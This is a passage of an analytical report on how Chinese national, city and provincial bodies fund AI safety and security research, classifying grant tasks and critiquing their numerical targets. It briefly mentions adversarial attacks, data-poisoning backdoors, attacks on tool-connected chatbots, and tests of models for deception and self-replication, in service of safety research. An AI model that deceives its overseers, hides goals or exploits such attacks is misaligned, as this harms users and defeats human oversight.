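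Younger researchers have even more reason to rely on ordinary grants, because the two special calls and the explainable AI plan all required a senior title and barred postdocs from applying. Li Menghan reports in *China to boost youth science funding by over 50% in 2026* that the NSFC expected to expand its separate fund for young scientists by 12,000 projects in 2026, a rise of more than 50 percent. With so many new grants, some will probably go to people working on AI.

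Official figures don't show how many AI safety projects the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) funds. Its 2026 budget allocates 41.86 billion yuan ($6 billion) to the science fund, 6 percent more than the foundation spent in 2025, but has no line for AI or for safety. CGTN's *China boosts 2026 science funding, focusing on basic research* (2026) reports that the science fund line covers 18 program categories. These are types of grant, not research subjects.

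The budget table is also incomplete. The science items listed for 2026 add up to 3.5 billion yuan ($500 million) less than the stated total for science and technology, and those for 2025 add up to 14.1 billion yuan ($2 billion) less. The NSFC says its overall budget fell because it is spending less on major national science and technology projects, so the missing item is probably money for those projects. Any estimate of safety research's share of the NSFC budget depends on whether that money is counted.

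The foundation's support for AI research has grown. In *Data and Research Hotspot Analyses* (2025), Xie, Zhang and other NSFC staff found that the foundation received 2.06 times as many AI grant applications in 2024 as in 2018, but awarded only 1.46 times as many grants, worth 1.55 times as much in total. An applicant's chance of success therefore fell by roughly 30 percent. A safety proposal now competes with many more proposals, most of which presumably aim to make AI more capable or apply it.

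These ratios do not measure AI's share of the NSFC's money, and a share based on one subject code would be too low. The foundation's code for AI is F06, but the two special calls also accepted applications under F02, another information sciences code, and the explainable AI plan uses T01. A grant on AI liability might be filed under management science. Counting only F06 grants would therefore miss some safety projects, and searching those grants for the word "safety" would miss more.

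Counting grants by hand is possible but slow. The foundation announces the results of its main annual competition in August, and some universities then publish their own lists. For example, *9 approved projects, a funding rate of 40.9%* (2025), from the School of Future Technology at the South China University of Technology, lists two General Program grants, six for young scientists and one for a foreign scholar. The funding rate implies 22 applications. Covering the whole country would mean collecting thousands of similar lists, and would still miss grants at universities that publish nothing.

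The hardest step is deciding which projects count as safety research, and a complete list of titles wouldn't be enough to do it. The special calls describe each research direction in a paragraph, which is enough to distinguish copyright protection from interpretability. For an ordinary grant, the details are in a proposal that the public normally can't read, so a project called "trustworthy large models" would count only in the high totals.

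## What do the New Generation AI megaproject and the Key Research Program pay for?

Since 2018 these two programs have offered money for protecting models from attack, making them more reliable and, in one case, drafting AI law. None of the tasks examined below is clearly in class 1 (frontier risk and alignment), although a few are defined loosely enough that a team could do alignment work under them. The programs' application guides describe each task in detail and usually list the tests a finished project has to pass, so an outsider can classify most tasks without seeing any team's proposal. This is rarely possible with ordinary NSFC grants.

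### The megaproject from 2018 to 2022

In its *2018 Application Guide*, MOST offered 870 million yuan ($124 million) for 16 tasks and mentioned safety only in passing. A task on new kinds of neural network listed half a dozen topics, including explainability and adversarial attacks, which alter an input so that the model gets it wrong. The *Consultation Draft of the 2018 Application Guide* has nearly the same list but does not mention attacks or security, so MOST added them after the draft.

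Another 2018 task combined human judgement with machine learning, partly to avoid risky decisions and "loss of control of the system" (系统失控). Its stated goal was for people and machines to solve complex problems together. MOST attributed the risks to the limitations of AI rather than its power, so although "loss of control" sounds like a frontier risk, the task belongs at most in the high total for class 1.

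MOST went much further in its 2020 guide, which divided 560 million yuan among 22 tasks. One of them, the "AI safety theory and verification platform", was entirely about *anquan*. Much of it concerned formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system cannot behave in certain ways. A team might prove, for example, that no change below a certain size to a photo of a stop sign can make a network misread it. MOST also wanted:

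- automatic tests for AI software, both with and without access to its inner workings
- training methods that make models provably resistant to malicious inputs
- joint checks of hardware and software in safety-critical systems
- safety assessment over a system's whole life

The winning team had to verify at least three common deep learning models with a million or more parameters, and run defence tests on networks with 100 million parameters. It also had to deliver at least three automated techniques for attack and defence, and a platform for simulating attacks on AI systems. More of these targets concern attackers than accidents, so the task's primary class is 3 (security of models and data). It also counts toward the high total for class 2 (robustness, interpretability and reliability).

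The guide does not list budgets for individual tasks. If the funding were split equally, each task would receive about 25 million yuan ($3.6 million), and the required matching funds would add at least 50 million yuan.

Two other tasks from 2020 show how titles can mislead. "Safe and trustworthy human-machine co-driving" is class 2 work on cars that share control with a driver. The team had to measure how quickly the system decides who should be in control in an emergency, and drivers had to rate the system's predictability at 8 out of 10 or better. "Risk perception in complex social information networks" sounds just as relevant but falls outside all five classes. The risks in its title were risks to society, and the team had to collect information from 100,000 public sources in at least 20 languages and use AI to analyse it.

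MOST's *2021 Application Guide* (2021) offered 534 million yuan ($76 million) for 21 tasks but no longer included the dedicated safety task. The closest was a class 3 task on machine learning that protects private data, which included defences against adversarial inputs and data poisoning. The team had to show that its methods worked across a million devices.

MOST also planned up to four projects on cause and effect. A network trained on photos of cows in fields may learn to recognise grass instead of cows, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The teams had to find ways to remove such false associations, which MOST expected to improve models' safety, robustness and explainability. These projects are class 2 work, and they needed no commercial partner because MOST set no matching requirement for theory.

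By 2022 the budget had fallen to 472 million yuan ($67 million) for 16 tasks. The *2022 Application Guide*, which MOST made visible only to registered users of its grant system, includes safety in three of them.

MOST set aside 40 million yuan ($5.7 million) for young scientists, to fund up to eight projects of up to 5 million yuan ($710,000) each. Male leaders had to be under 38 and female leaders under 40. The projects were meant to overcome AI's bottlenecks, which MOST listed as generalisation, cooperation, evolution, and being "safe and trustworthy". Applicants could pick part of the topic and propose their own targets. An alignment project would have qualified, but the task also covered chip design, so MOST could have filled all eight places with chip design projects.

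MOST planned to fund up to eight one-year projects on **foundation models**, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses, and to give the best projects more money later. The teams were to make models easier to explain and therefore more credible. One target was a statistically significant 20 percent rise in credibility (可信性) after the team added knowledge to the model. But the guide doesn't define credibility, so a team could have measured factual accuracy, users' opinions or something else. Teams could also choose which targets to take on, and most of the other targets concerned capability, computing and efficiency. The task counts only in the high total for class 2.

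**Legislation for trustworthy AI** was in class 5 (law, ethics and governance). Researchers had to study how transparent, fair, controllable and accountable algorithms are, then propose laws, a system for auditing algorithms and a way to assess the risks of AI products. MOST required the team to review at least ten existing legal regimes to see whether they fit AI, run at least five social experiments and produce at least 20 legislative proposals, technical standards or reports.

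### The turn to AI for science

MOST included two tasks on AI for science in 2022. In the 2026 guide, the megaproject office devoted five of its six tasks to AI research assistants, scientific data and scientific computing, and the sixth to making such systems more reliable. The Key Research Program has also moved toward AI for science. NYU Shanghai's notice *2025 AI-Driven Scientific Research Projects under the National Key R&D Program* (2025) advertised a call for "disruptive" technologies that combine AI with theory, simulation and experiments.

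It is less clear when the megaproject changed direction, because a comparison of the 2022 and 2026 guides would miss any safety tasks from the 2023 and 2024 calls or the first batch of 2025 projects. The Shanghai government's notice about that batch gives the application dates, 7 to 30 November, but no topics or budget.

The safety task in the 2026 guide is called "scientific hallucination detection and repair and mechanism alignment toolkit". A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. "Alignment" here means that a model's reasoning agrees with the mechanisms of nature rather than with human intentions.

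The megaproject office listed several ways in which AI could mislead a scientist. A model might invent a reference, propose an experiment that nobody could carry out, or give an explanation that sounds coherent but gets cause and effect backwards. When several AI agents work together, one agent's mistake can grow as others build on it. The office also listed poisoned external tools, which are a security problem.

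The toolkit has to meet these targets:

| What the toolkit must do | Minimum result |
|---|---|
| Trace where data came from | 85 percent accuracy |
| Notice out-of-date knowledge | 80 percent accuracy |
| Find fake citations | 90 percent, for both the detection rate and accuracy |
| Detect and repair known hallucinations, breaches of scientific laws, unworkable proposals and at least ten new types of *anquan* risk | 90 percent accuracy |
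| Reduce hallucinations in core uses without weakening the model's general abilities | 15 percent fall |
| Make more of the model's proposals workable | 15 percent rise |

The teams must also build a benchmark covering at least ten scientific subfields and apply their tools in three research fields. Three teams will work on the problem in parallel under what the guide calls a "horse race" system.

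This is useful class 2 work. It may also belong in the high total for class 3, because the guide doesn't list the ten new risks. A team could include AI agents that deceive their users, though nothing in the guide encourages this.

Three projects is also a small share of the batch, which allows for up to 43. The biggest task covers up to 18 projects on AI agents that form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results in fields such as chemistry, drug discovery and crop breeding. The agents must succeed at 95 percent of their main tasks, raise research efficiency by 200 percent, attract 30,000 users and contribute to at least five scientific breakthroughs. The guide mentions safe operation and operating constraints. An agent that is good at chemistry could help someone make a toxin, but none of the targets tests whether it would refuse.

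NYU Shanghai posted its notice about the call in June 2026, with a deadline of 16 July. The words "first batch" suggest that more calls will follow, but no second batch for 2026 was known by early December.

### The cyberspace security governance program

The Key Research Program has funded security research under at least two themes. An earlier one, "cyberspace security", ran from 2016 to 2020 and had 49 planned tasks. Its 2018 call offered 153 million yuan ($22 million) for six of them, according to MOST's *2018 Application Guide for Cyberspace Security* (2017).

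The later theme, "cyberspace security governance" (网络空间安全治理), had a larger call in 2022. MOST's *2022 Application Guide for Cyberspace Security Governance* offered 366 million yuan ($52 million) for 26 tasks lasting up to three years. The total included 2 million yuan ($290,000) for each of five young-scientist projects.

Most of the program's tasks protect things other than AI, including domain name servers, weather satellites, industrial controllers and underwater systems, so counting the whole program as AI safety funding would be a serious mistake. One young-scientist project has "endogenous security" in its title, but its targets concern attacks on computer networks. The program also has tasks on misinformation and recommendation algorithms, which are closer to content control than to AI safety.

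Two tasks do protect AI models. One, which is plainly class 3, is a basic research task on distributed learning, in which several computers train a model together. Attackers can steal the training data, copy the model or tamper with it. The team had to detect more than 98 percent of such attacks while losing no more than 5 percent of the model's accuracy.

The other is task 2.8, on safety assessment and risk monitoring for algorithms.

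### Task 2.8 in detail

MOST designed this task to help the state govern the algorithms behind internet information services and to make AI more transparent, trustworthy and controllable for its users. The guide dates from spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so MOST probably had in mind algorithms that rank posts or recommend videos. The wording was broad enough to also cover language models.

The research has several parts, and each part leads to something the team had to deliver.

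| Research | Required result |
|---|---|
| Study why AI algorithms are vulnerable, and how the assumptions built into them affect what they learn | A map of threats covering at least 100 mainstream algorithms and models |
| Study how attackers and defenders respond to each other, and develop systems that learn to protect themselves | A platform for mock attacks and defence, supporting at least three machine learning frameworks |
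| Prevent reverse engineering and find backdoors hidden in data | Tools that detect at least 100 attack methods with 90 percent accuracy, and a proposed standard for data security |
| Find flaws in algorithms and study how risks arise and change | A sandbox, or isolated test environment, that monitors risks from data collection through training to the model's decisions |
| Put the methods to use | A demonstration platform that monitors and assesses algorithms across the country |

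The sandbox had to run on a Chinese supercomputer capable of 1,000 petaflops, or a billion billion calculations per second. MOST wanted the demonstration platform to cover at least 80 percent of algorithms in "key fields" and to have nodes in at least three provinces. These would be part of a "national-level comprehensive AI defence system" linking the central government with the regions.

The task's primary class is 3 because its mock attacks, detection tools and data standard all concern hostile action. Its sandbox and monitoring platform could also catch ordinary failures, so the task counts toward the high total for class 2.

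The platform might eventually help with frontier risks too. A government that can inspect a model during training and after release is more likely to notice dangerous abilities, and sandbox testing would carry over to more capable algorithms. But the guide has no test for dangerous abilities, deception or resistance to human control, and it doesn't require a way for officials to stop a model that fails. It also doesn't say which risks the platform should look for, and a platform that could inspect most of the country's important algorithms would also be useful for checking whether they promote the political content the government wants.

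The guide also doesn't name the key fields in the monitoring target or explain how to count the algorithms in them, so a team could more easily reach 80 percent by defining the fields narrowly.

The task also looks ambitious for its likely budget. Excluding the young-scientist money, the other 21 tasks averaged about 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) each, which the 1:1 matching rule would double. That is enough for software and a demonstration in three provinces, but it seems very little for a national defence system, which would need other money to build and run. The guide shows what MOST ordered, but not whether anyone built the platform.

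### After 2022

MOST shrank the program the following year. Its *2023 Application Guide* offered 228 million yuan ($33 million), 38 percent less than in 2022, for 19 tasks. It normally planned one project per task, while the earlier guide allowed two. It kept the same four technical directions, and AI models fit best under the one covering the governance of new technologies and applications.

It is unclear whether the cyberspace security governance theme continued. In December 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) published guides for seven Key Research Program themes, including intelligent robots and "advanced computing and emerging software", but not cyberspace security governance. This doesn't prove the theme had ended, because the ministry was publishing guides only for the themes it leads, and another body may have taken this one over.

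The program's goals ran to 2025, though, and the "cyberspace security" program before it also followed a five-year cycle. A successor for 2026 to 2030 would fit that pattern, but none has come to light. Since the 2022 projects could last up to three years, some were probably still spending money in 2025.

### Matching funds in the guides

The share of the cost that the central government does not cover has varied by program, year and type of research. "None" in the table means the guide sets no minimum.

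| Guide | Central money | Minimum matching funds per yuan of central money |
|---|---|---|
| Megaproject 2018 | 870 million yuan | Theory: none; general technologies: 1; chips: 2 |
| Megaproject 2020 | 560 million yuan | Theory: none; sensors and chips: 1; everything else: 2 |
| Megaproject 2021 | 534 million yuan | Theory: none; two farming tasks: 4; everything else: 2 |
| Megaproject 2022 | 472 million yuan | Theory, most AI for science and the law study: none; everything else: 2 |
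| Megaproject 2026, first batch | Not stated | All tasks: 4 |
| Cyberspace security governance 2022 | 366 million yuan | Basic research: none; everything else: 1 |
| Cyberspace security governance 2023 | 228 million yuan | Young scientists: none; general technologies: 1.5 |

MOST had already used the 4:1 ratio before 2026 for a farming information service and a system for diagnosing livestock diseases, both of which have obvious commercial users. The bigger change is that the 2026 guide requires matching funds for every project, including those on hallucination. From 2018 to 2022, a university group could apply for a theory project without finding a partner to share the cost.

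The 2026 batch contains no theory tasks, so the megaproject office may still exempt theory in other calls.

### What the targets reward

MOST's notice for the 2021 megaproject call required each proposal to cover all the assessment targets for its task. Inspectors also judge the finished project by its targets, so a team has good reason to plan its work around them and treat the rest of the research description as secondary.

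The research a call asks for doesn't always match the targets it sets. In 2021, MOST asked for research on training large groups of AI agents. It said good ways to evaluate them were lacking and listed "safe interaction" among the technologies it wanted. The targets, however, were to train at least 1,000 agents at once, to run at least 10 percent faster than existing software and to try the technology in fields such as traffic control. A team could meet these targets without learning anything about whether the agents were safe.

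One target of a 2022 task on cooperation between people and machines was to raise users' trust in the system by at least 20 percent. A friendlier voice might meet this target without making the system more reliable, and people who trust a machine more than its reliability warrants may stop checking its work.

The early guides set fewer numerical targets. In 2018, MOST described its goals in a few sentences and let applicants propose their own targets. From 2020 it wrote most of the targets itself, which made it easier to compare projects and detect failures.

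Numbers work well for some safety problems. A citation is either real or fake, so someone can test a tool on 1,000 citations and count its mistakes. But a score of 90 percent can mean different things. If 50 of the citations are fake and the tool finds 45 of them, its detection rate is 90 percent. If the score instead measures accuracy, the share of all 1,000 citations labeled correctly, the tool can make 100 mistakes and still reach 90 percent. It could miss five fakes and wrongly flag 95 real citations, so that about two-thirds of its warnings were false alarms.

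The target of reducing hallucinations by 15 percent is ambiguous too. If a model makes false statements in 20 percent of its answers, meeting the target could mean lowering that rate to 17 percent or, if the 15 percent is in percentage points, to 5 percent.

Attack detection is harder to measure because attackers change their methods. A team could meet the target in task 2.8 by collecting 100 known attacks and building a detector for them. The detector would be useful, but a high score would be weak evidence that it could detect new attacks.

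Fixed targets can also go out of date before a project ends. The 2020 safety task could last up to five years, and its verification target was a million parameters. By 2022, MOST wanted teams to support the training of models with more than 100 billion parameters, 100,000 times as many. A verification method that works on the smaller network may be too slow to use on the larger one.

Alignment research has all of these problems, and it often has no known correct results to test against. To report that a tool detects 90 percent of deceptive answers, researchers need to know which answers are deceptive. They can sometimes arrange this by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking another team to find it, and a ministry could set a reasonable numerical target for such a test. But a model that researchers taught to deceive may behave differently from one that learned to deceive by itself,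 so success would be only partial evidence that the tool works.

Nobody yet knows which percentage to measure for more basic questions, such as how people can supervise a system that understands its work better than they do. A project that showed why a promising method fails could be very valuable to the field and still not pass its inspection.

The programs have left some room for this kind of research. The 2022 young-scientist task let teams set their own targets, although these had to be "tangible and specific". For many tasks, MOST could fund two teams with different approaches and decide after the first phase how to continue. But the 2026 guide sets numerical targets for all six tasks and gives teams two years to meet them. An ordinary NSFC grant suits an open question about alignment better than the megaproject, which is good for turning an idea into a working tool once someone has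 found a way to test it.

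## How do Shanghai, Beijing and other local governments fund safety research?

Local governments fund safety research by supporting laboratories and running grant competitions. The competitions are easier to study. In recent calls from Shanghai, Beijing, Fujian and Hunan, the relevant topics are mostly about attacks on models, fake content and reliability, and none is clearly in class 1 (frontier risk and alignment). The laboratories do some class 1 work, but they can pay for it from general budgets, where outsiders can't see what it costs.

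### How a city pays for a laboratory

A city can give a new laboratory a founding grant to hire its first staff and buy equipment, then an annual core budget for salaries and running costs. It can also provide a building cheaply or for free, pay for computing, and give the laboratory project money to pass on to other researchers. The project money is the easiest to trace because it usually comes with a public call for proposals.

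The word "laboratory" covers two kinds of institution. A city "key laboratory" usually belongs to a university, a hospital or a company. In December 2025 the Shanghai science commission approved ten new key laboratories, including ones for robots, optical chips and nuclear safety, but none for AI safety. The closest match in an earlier list of fifteen is a laboratory for the cybersecurity of connected cars, run by Shanghai University and the carmaker SAIC. In the December notice, the commission tells the host institutions to support their laboratories and doesn't mention any city money.

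The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a separate institution with its own staff. It is what China calls a "new-type research institution" (新型研发机构). The Shanghai science commission says it gives these institutions long-term funding if they take on strategic tasks. They can be public institutions, non-profits or companies, and their legal form affects which accounts they have to publish.

The commission's 2025 budget, the most likely place to find the laboratory's core budget, has no line for AI. It totals 7.18 billion yuan ($1 billion), including 2.4 billion yuan ($343 million) for basic research and 1.85 billion yuan ($265 million) for applied research. The city treasury provides 6.16 billion yuan ($880 million) of the total, 687 million yuan more than in 2024, mainly because the commission took on new duties in a government reorganization.

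The budget covers 27 units, including the commission itself but not the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It does cover the city's brain science center, so it includes explanations and amounts for the center's projects. The center planned to spend 5.28 million yuan on brain maps, 3.17 million on brain development research and 3 million on brain stimulation, a total of 11.45 million yuan ($1.6 million). If the AI laboratory were a unit of the commission, outsiders might be able to look up a safety project in the same way.

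The laboratory may still get money from the commission. The budget sets aside 1.17 billion yuan ($167 million) from the treasury for special basic research projects, and the table doesn't name the recipients. Another city department or a district could also be funding the laboratory. Its absence from the list of units therefore reflects how the city keeps its accounts and can't be used to estimate how much the laboratory receives.

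Computing can cost far more than a research grant. In 2025 ShanghaiTech University, which is separate from the laboratory, invited bids for 31 servers with AI chips and related equipment, at a maximum price of 40 million yuan ($5.7 million). That is about 1.3 million yuan ($184,000) per server, more than twice a typical city grant of 500,000 yuan.

Another unit in the commission's budget has a data center for satellite images, with 15 server cabinets and a rated power of 500 kilowatts. It planned to spend about 5 million yuan ($710,000) in 2025 on running the center and its data services. A large AI laboratory would need much more.

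### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The laboratory opened in 2020. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the US think tank IAPS of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the US and UK safety institutes, describes it as government-backed. The laboratory's main purpose is to support China's AI industry and make technical breakthroughs. Safety is not its stated focus, so counting its whole budget as safety funding would be wrong, even if the figure were published.

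It has nevertheless done a good deal of relevant work. IAPS highlights three projects:

- OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models, which includes tests of truthfulness and of resistance to adversarial attacks
- SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests that covers toxic content, manipulation, and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons
- FLAMES, a test of value alignment

The weapons questions in SALAD-Bench belong in class 1, and the truthfulness tests belong in class 2 (robustness, interpretability and reliability). FLAMES could belong in class 1 or class 4 (content security and political value alignment), depending on whose values it tests.

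The laboratory has since done more work on frontier risk. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing such risks, and the laboratory tested leading models for deception, self-replication and other dangerous behaviour. It also released SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model it trained with safety as an explicit goal.

The only sums linked to the laboratory by name in official documents are the grants in the call described below. Neither that call nor the commission's budget gives the laboratory's founding grant, core budget, building costs or spending on computers. Some of those figures may be in the laboratory's accounts or in tenders. Press reports could also help, but a reported "investment" in a laboratory may combine several years of spending or include money from companies.

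### The 2025 call for research on large models

In the April 2025 call, the city's science commission and the laboratory offered grants in nine technical directions. They would fund up to two one-year projects in each direction, at 500,000 yuan ($71,000) per project. The NSFC offered the same terms for its generative AI projects in January 2024.

Two of the nine directions concern safety or security. The first is traceable model architectures. When a language model answers a question about a drug dose, it normally can't show where the number came from, because its knowledge is spread across billions of internal values. The call proposes that researchers could either link pieces of knowledge explicitly while training the model or give it an external memory. With the memory, a doctor might be able to check which entries the model used for its answer. Teams had to demonstrate tracing from start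 to finish on at least one task.

This is class 2 work, and it would make false statements easier to catch. It would be less useful against deception, because a model can cite a correct source and still select its facts to mislead.

The other direction is **forensics of generated content**. Teams had to build tools that recognise AI-generated media in several formats, even when someone has tried to disguise it, and identify the model that produced it. The stated reason is the *anquan* risk from generated content. The primary class is 4 because the main aim is to find fakes. The direction also counts toward the high total for class 3 (security of models and data) because it includes work on disguised fakes.

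Most of the other directions aim to make AI more capable, including in scientific reasoning, understanding long videos, better training data and finer control of robot hands. Three of them would make AI more autonomous: robots that teach themselves new skills, models that keep changing in response to their surroundings, and agents that can plan long tasks. The call's stated goal for the agents is "a higher level of autonomy". It includes no matching goal for human oversight, even though models that keep changing after release are harder to test.

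The call also offers a second phase. Projects rated excellent can compete for another 1 million yuan ($143,000), but only one project in each direction can get it. The most the whole call could cost is therefore:

| Part of the call | First phase | Second phase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable architectures | 1 million yuan | 1 million | 2 million |
| Forensics of generated content | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |
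| Seven other technical directions | 7 million | 7 million | 14 million |
| Research on how to manage the program | 0.75 million | 0.25 million | 1 million |
| All | 9.75 million | 9.25 million | 19 million |

The two relevant directions could receive at most 4 million yuan ($570,000), about a fifth of the total, with half for reliability and half for detecting fakes. The entire call would cost 19 million yuan ($2.7 million), less than half the cost of ShanghaiTech's servers.

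Actual spending will probably be lower, because the city didn't have to fill every place and a direction in which no team earns an excellent rating gets no second phase. The two robot projects on the city's award list started in November 2025. If the others did too, their first year ended around October 2026, so decisions about the second phase are either very recent or still to come.

The last row of the table covers studies of the program itself, for which the commission and the laboratory offered up to three grants of at most 250,000 yuan ($36,000) each. The researchers would use surveys and interviews to find out whether the program's new management methods work. These projects fall outside the five classes because they are about managing research, but they could produce better evidence of the funding's results than the national programs usually publish.

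### The laboratory as a funder

Besides helping to choose the topics, the laboratory collected the applications and negotiated the contracts. Applicants had about three weeks to apply and had to deliver five signed paper copies to its offices. Before signing a contract, the laboratory negotiated with each winning team over what the team would produce, which targets it had to meet and how the results would be tested. A team that couldn't reach agreement lost its grant.

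This arrangement could suit alignment research because a team with an open question can first explain what a useful result would look like, whereas the megaproject fixes most of its numerical targets before anyone applies. The laboratory also has people who know how to test models for dangerous behaviour. But the city would first have to offer a direction on alignment, and it did not offer one in April 2025.

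The negotiations also make the projects harder for outsiders to classify, because the call describes the research but not the final targets, which the parties settle in private. A traceability project's target might be to find false medical claims, which is class 2, or to prove that a company's documents were used in training, which is closer to data protection.

Budgets had to follow the laboratory's rules for its "special basic research funds". This suggests the city gives the money to the laboratory, which then pays the teams, though this isn't explicit in the call. If so, adding these grants to the laboratory's total income would count the same money twice.

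The laboratory's own research is closer to frontier safety than the research it commissioned in this call. SALAD-Bench covers biological weapons, and the laboratory's 2025 tests covered deception, but none of the nine directions mentions either. A funding database built only from calls would therefore make Shanghai look less interested in frontier risk than it is.

Shanghai's other calls add little to its funding for safety research. The city's 2025 "Explorer" guide, which takes its research problems from companies, offers 1 million yuan for a two-year project on corrosion in nuclear reactors. That is twice the laboratory's standard grant but the same amount per year. In 2026 the city's economy and information technology commission invited proposals on applications of AI and AI for science, and neither theme covers safety research. The commission wanted robots in factories, shops and care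 homes.

### Beijing's two institutes

Beijing's city government and MOST backed the creation of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in 2018. Like the Shanghai laboratory, it both develops advanced AI and does safety work. Two of its senior figures, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, have publicly expressed concern about extreme risks from AI.

IAPS found some technical safety work at BAAI but thought its biggest contribution was probably international. The academy's annual conference has included a safety forum where Chinese scientists spoke alongside foreign experts such as Stuart Russell. It has also been closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where Chinese and Western researchers signed joint statements about the dangers of AI.

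Meetings like these cost far less than a computing cluster, but they may matter a great deal if they help governments agree on limits. Counting research grants misses this kind of support, because a city that pays for BAAI's staff and conference halls is supporting work on frontier risk that no application guide would list.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) opened in 2024 with support from the city government. Zeng Yi, a researcher known for his work on AI ethics, heads the institute. Its research includes tests of how well language models resist jailbreaks. Because safety is its main purpose, most of its budget would count as safety or governance spending, which isn't true of BAAI or the Shanghai laboratory. All three belong to CnAISDA.

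An official budget for Beijing-AISI would be one of the most useful numbers for estimating local spending. The city's support could be a yearly grant, free offices, or little more than official approval, and these would lead to very different totals. Estimating BAAI's safety spending would require both its budget and the share that went to safety.

### The Beijing Natural Science Foundation

The Beijing Natural Science Foundation is the city's smaller counterpart to the NSFC. Some of its grants come from joint funds with partners such as city districts and the electronics company Xiaomi. The foundation published guides to two batches of jointly funded projects for 2026. It calls them "reserve" guides (储备), which suggests that a listed topic may not get funded.

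The first and second batches are mostly about robots, rockets, energy and medicine, but at least seven topics, judging by their titles, are relevant to safety or security.

| Topic | Partner | Amount listed with the title | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly reliable AI agents for specialist work | City sub-center | 3 million yuan, 3 years | 2 |
| Defending a power company's language model when it connects to outside tools | Fengtai district | None | 3 |
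| Attacks on robots in open environments, and defences against them | Shunyi district | None | 3 |
| *Anquan* sensing and self-defence for humanoid robots | Beijing E-Town | None | 2 or 3 |
| *Anquan* tests for humanoid robots | Beijing E-Town | None | 2 or 3 |
| Recognising forbidden content on a user's own device | Haidian district | 1 million yuan, 2 years | 4 |
| *Anquan* verification of AI agents that control industrial equipment | Haidian district | None | 2 or 3 |

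The topic on reliable agents carries as much funding as six of Shanghai's first-phase grants. However, its title mentions only efficient ways to improve such agents, so the team could spend much of its time on speed or cost.

The power-company topic deals with a newer problem, protecting the connections between chatbots and other software. This is class 3 work. An attacker who tricks a chatbot that can only write text does limited damage, but if the chatbot can call other software, the same trick might make it read private records or send a command to equipment. The same protections could also help when a model misbehaves without an attacker, since a system that blocks dangerous commands can do so whatever caused them.

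For robots, *anquan* is especially hard to translate. An *anquan* test might check whether a humanoid robot falls on someone, or whether a hacker can take control of it. The three topics marked "2 or 3" therefore count toward only the high total for each class.

None of the seven titles mentions deception, loss of control or alignment with human intentions. Two titles in the second batch contain the word 对齐 (alignment), but both are about robot hands. One project transfers skills from a simulation to a real hand, and the other matches what a robot sees with what it feels.

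Robot hands appear in 18 of the 23 titles of Haidian's small "cultivation" grants for information technology in that batch, often with a specific job such as tightening bolts or handling circuit boards. The topics look like problems that local manufacturers want solved. A joint fund can respond quickly to local industry, but alignment research has fewer local customers and would probably need a partner such as a large AI company.

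As with the NSFC's joint funds, the titles don't show how the partners split the cost, and any share from Xiaomi would be private money. Only two of the seven safety topics have listed amounts, totaling 4 million yuan ($570,000). Two more, on the power company's model and on attacks on robots, are "key" projects. Other key projects in the guides' information technology sections range from 1 to 5 million yuan each, so these two could add 2 to 10 million yuan ($290,000 to $1.4 million). The remaining three are smaller grants for young researchers. Where the titles give an amount for this type of grant, it is 300,000 yuan ($43,000).

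### Provincial calls

In June 2025 Fujian's science department offered 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) for three 18-month AI projects. Two projects, at 3 million yuan each, were for making large models cheap enough to use in several industries. The third, at 2 million yuan ($290,000), was for protecting network data with "security-enhanced" models.

The third project's team has to automatically find weaknesses in AI models, including models whose data and inner workings it can't see, and train models to withstand attacks. This work is class 3. Other parts of the project use AI to find sensitive data and decide how strongly to protect it, which is ordinary data security. Counting the full 2 million yuan in class 3 therefore probably overstates the funding for protecting AI itself.

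A quarter of Fujian's money goes to security, but all of it funds one project. The conditions favoured teams with customers. Applicants needed at least three signed contracts for related work with companies, institutions or industry regulators, and the winning team has to demonstrate its technology in three fields. A company that sells data protection could meet these terms much more easily than a university group studying how models form goals.

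Hunan's 2026 guide has two relevant topics. The more detailed one is on watermarks and fake audio and video, and it has to be led by a company. The main targets are:

- recovering more than 96.5 percent of a hidden watermark after someone compresses or edits the video
- identifying fakes with at least 97.5 percent accuracy
- losing no more than 5 percent of that accuracy across at least three kinds of source
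- locating the altered part of an image with an overlap score of at least 0.7
- finding at least 100 users in two or more industries

The overlap score is the area shared by the region the tool marks and the region actually altered, divided by the total area the two cover. If both regions are the same size, they must share about 82 percent of their area to reach 0.7. The third target is valuable because a detector trained on one kind of video can fail on another. The project also protects copyright, but it belongs mainly in class 4 because of its detection targets.

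Hunan's other topic is "built-in safety of large models" (大模型内生安全). The guide lists it alongside new network designs, reasoning, machine learning, groups of AI agents and tools for science, with no description or targets of its own. The phrase could cover anything from protection against hackers to training a model to follow human intentions, and a team could apply under the same heading to build a faster network without doing any safety work. The topic therefore can't count in the low total for any class.

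The same guide also includes a video system for traffic management and policing, which a search for *anquan* or public security could return. Applicants can propose it only through the provincial police department, and it has to analyse at least 300 camera feeds at once and offer at least 60 algorithms. This is AI for public security, so it should not be counted as AI safety funding.

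## What is CnAISDA, and does it bring any money?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks. It represents China in talks with AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that other countries have set up to study and reduce the risks of AI. CnAISDA has no known budget. Its members seem to pay for its work, so it probably adds little to Chinese state spending on AI safety.

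### How it began

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which China attended. A year later, nine countries and the EU held the first meeting of an international network of institutes, and China was not a member. DigiChina suggests this was at least partly because China had no institute of its own.

Several Chinese groups were already competing to become the country's national AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a June 2024 conference in Beijing where Chinese panelists welcomed the idea of a national institute. Over the following months, new institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute. In September 2024, Zeng Yi, the head of Beijing-AISI, showed a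 slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

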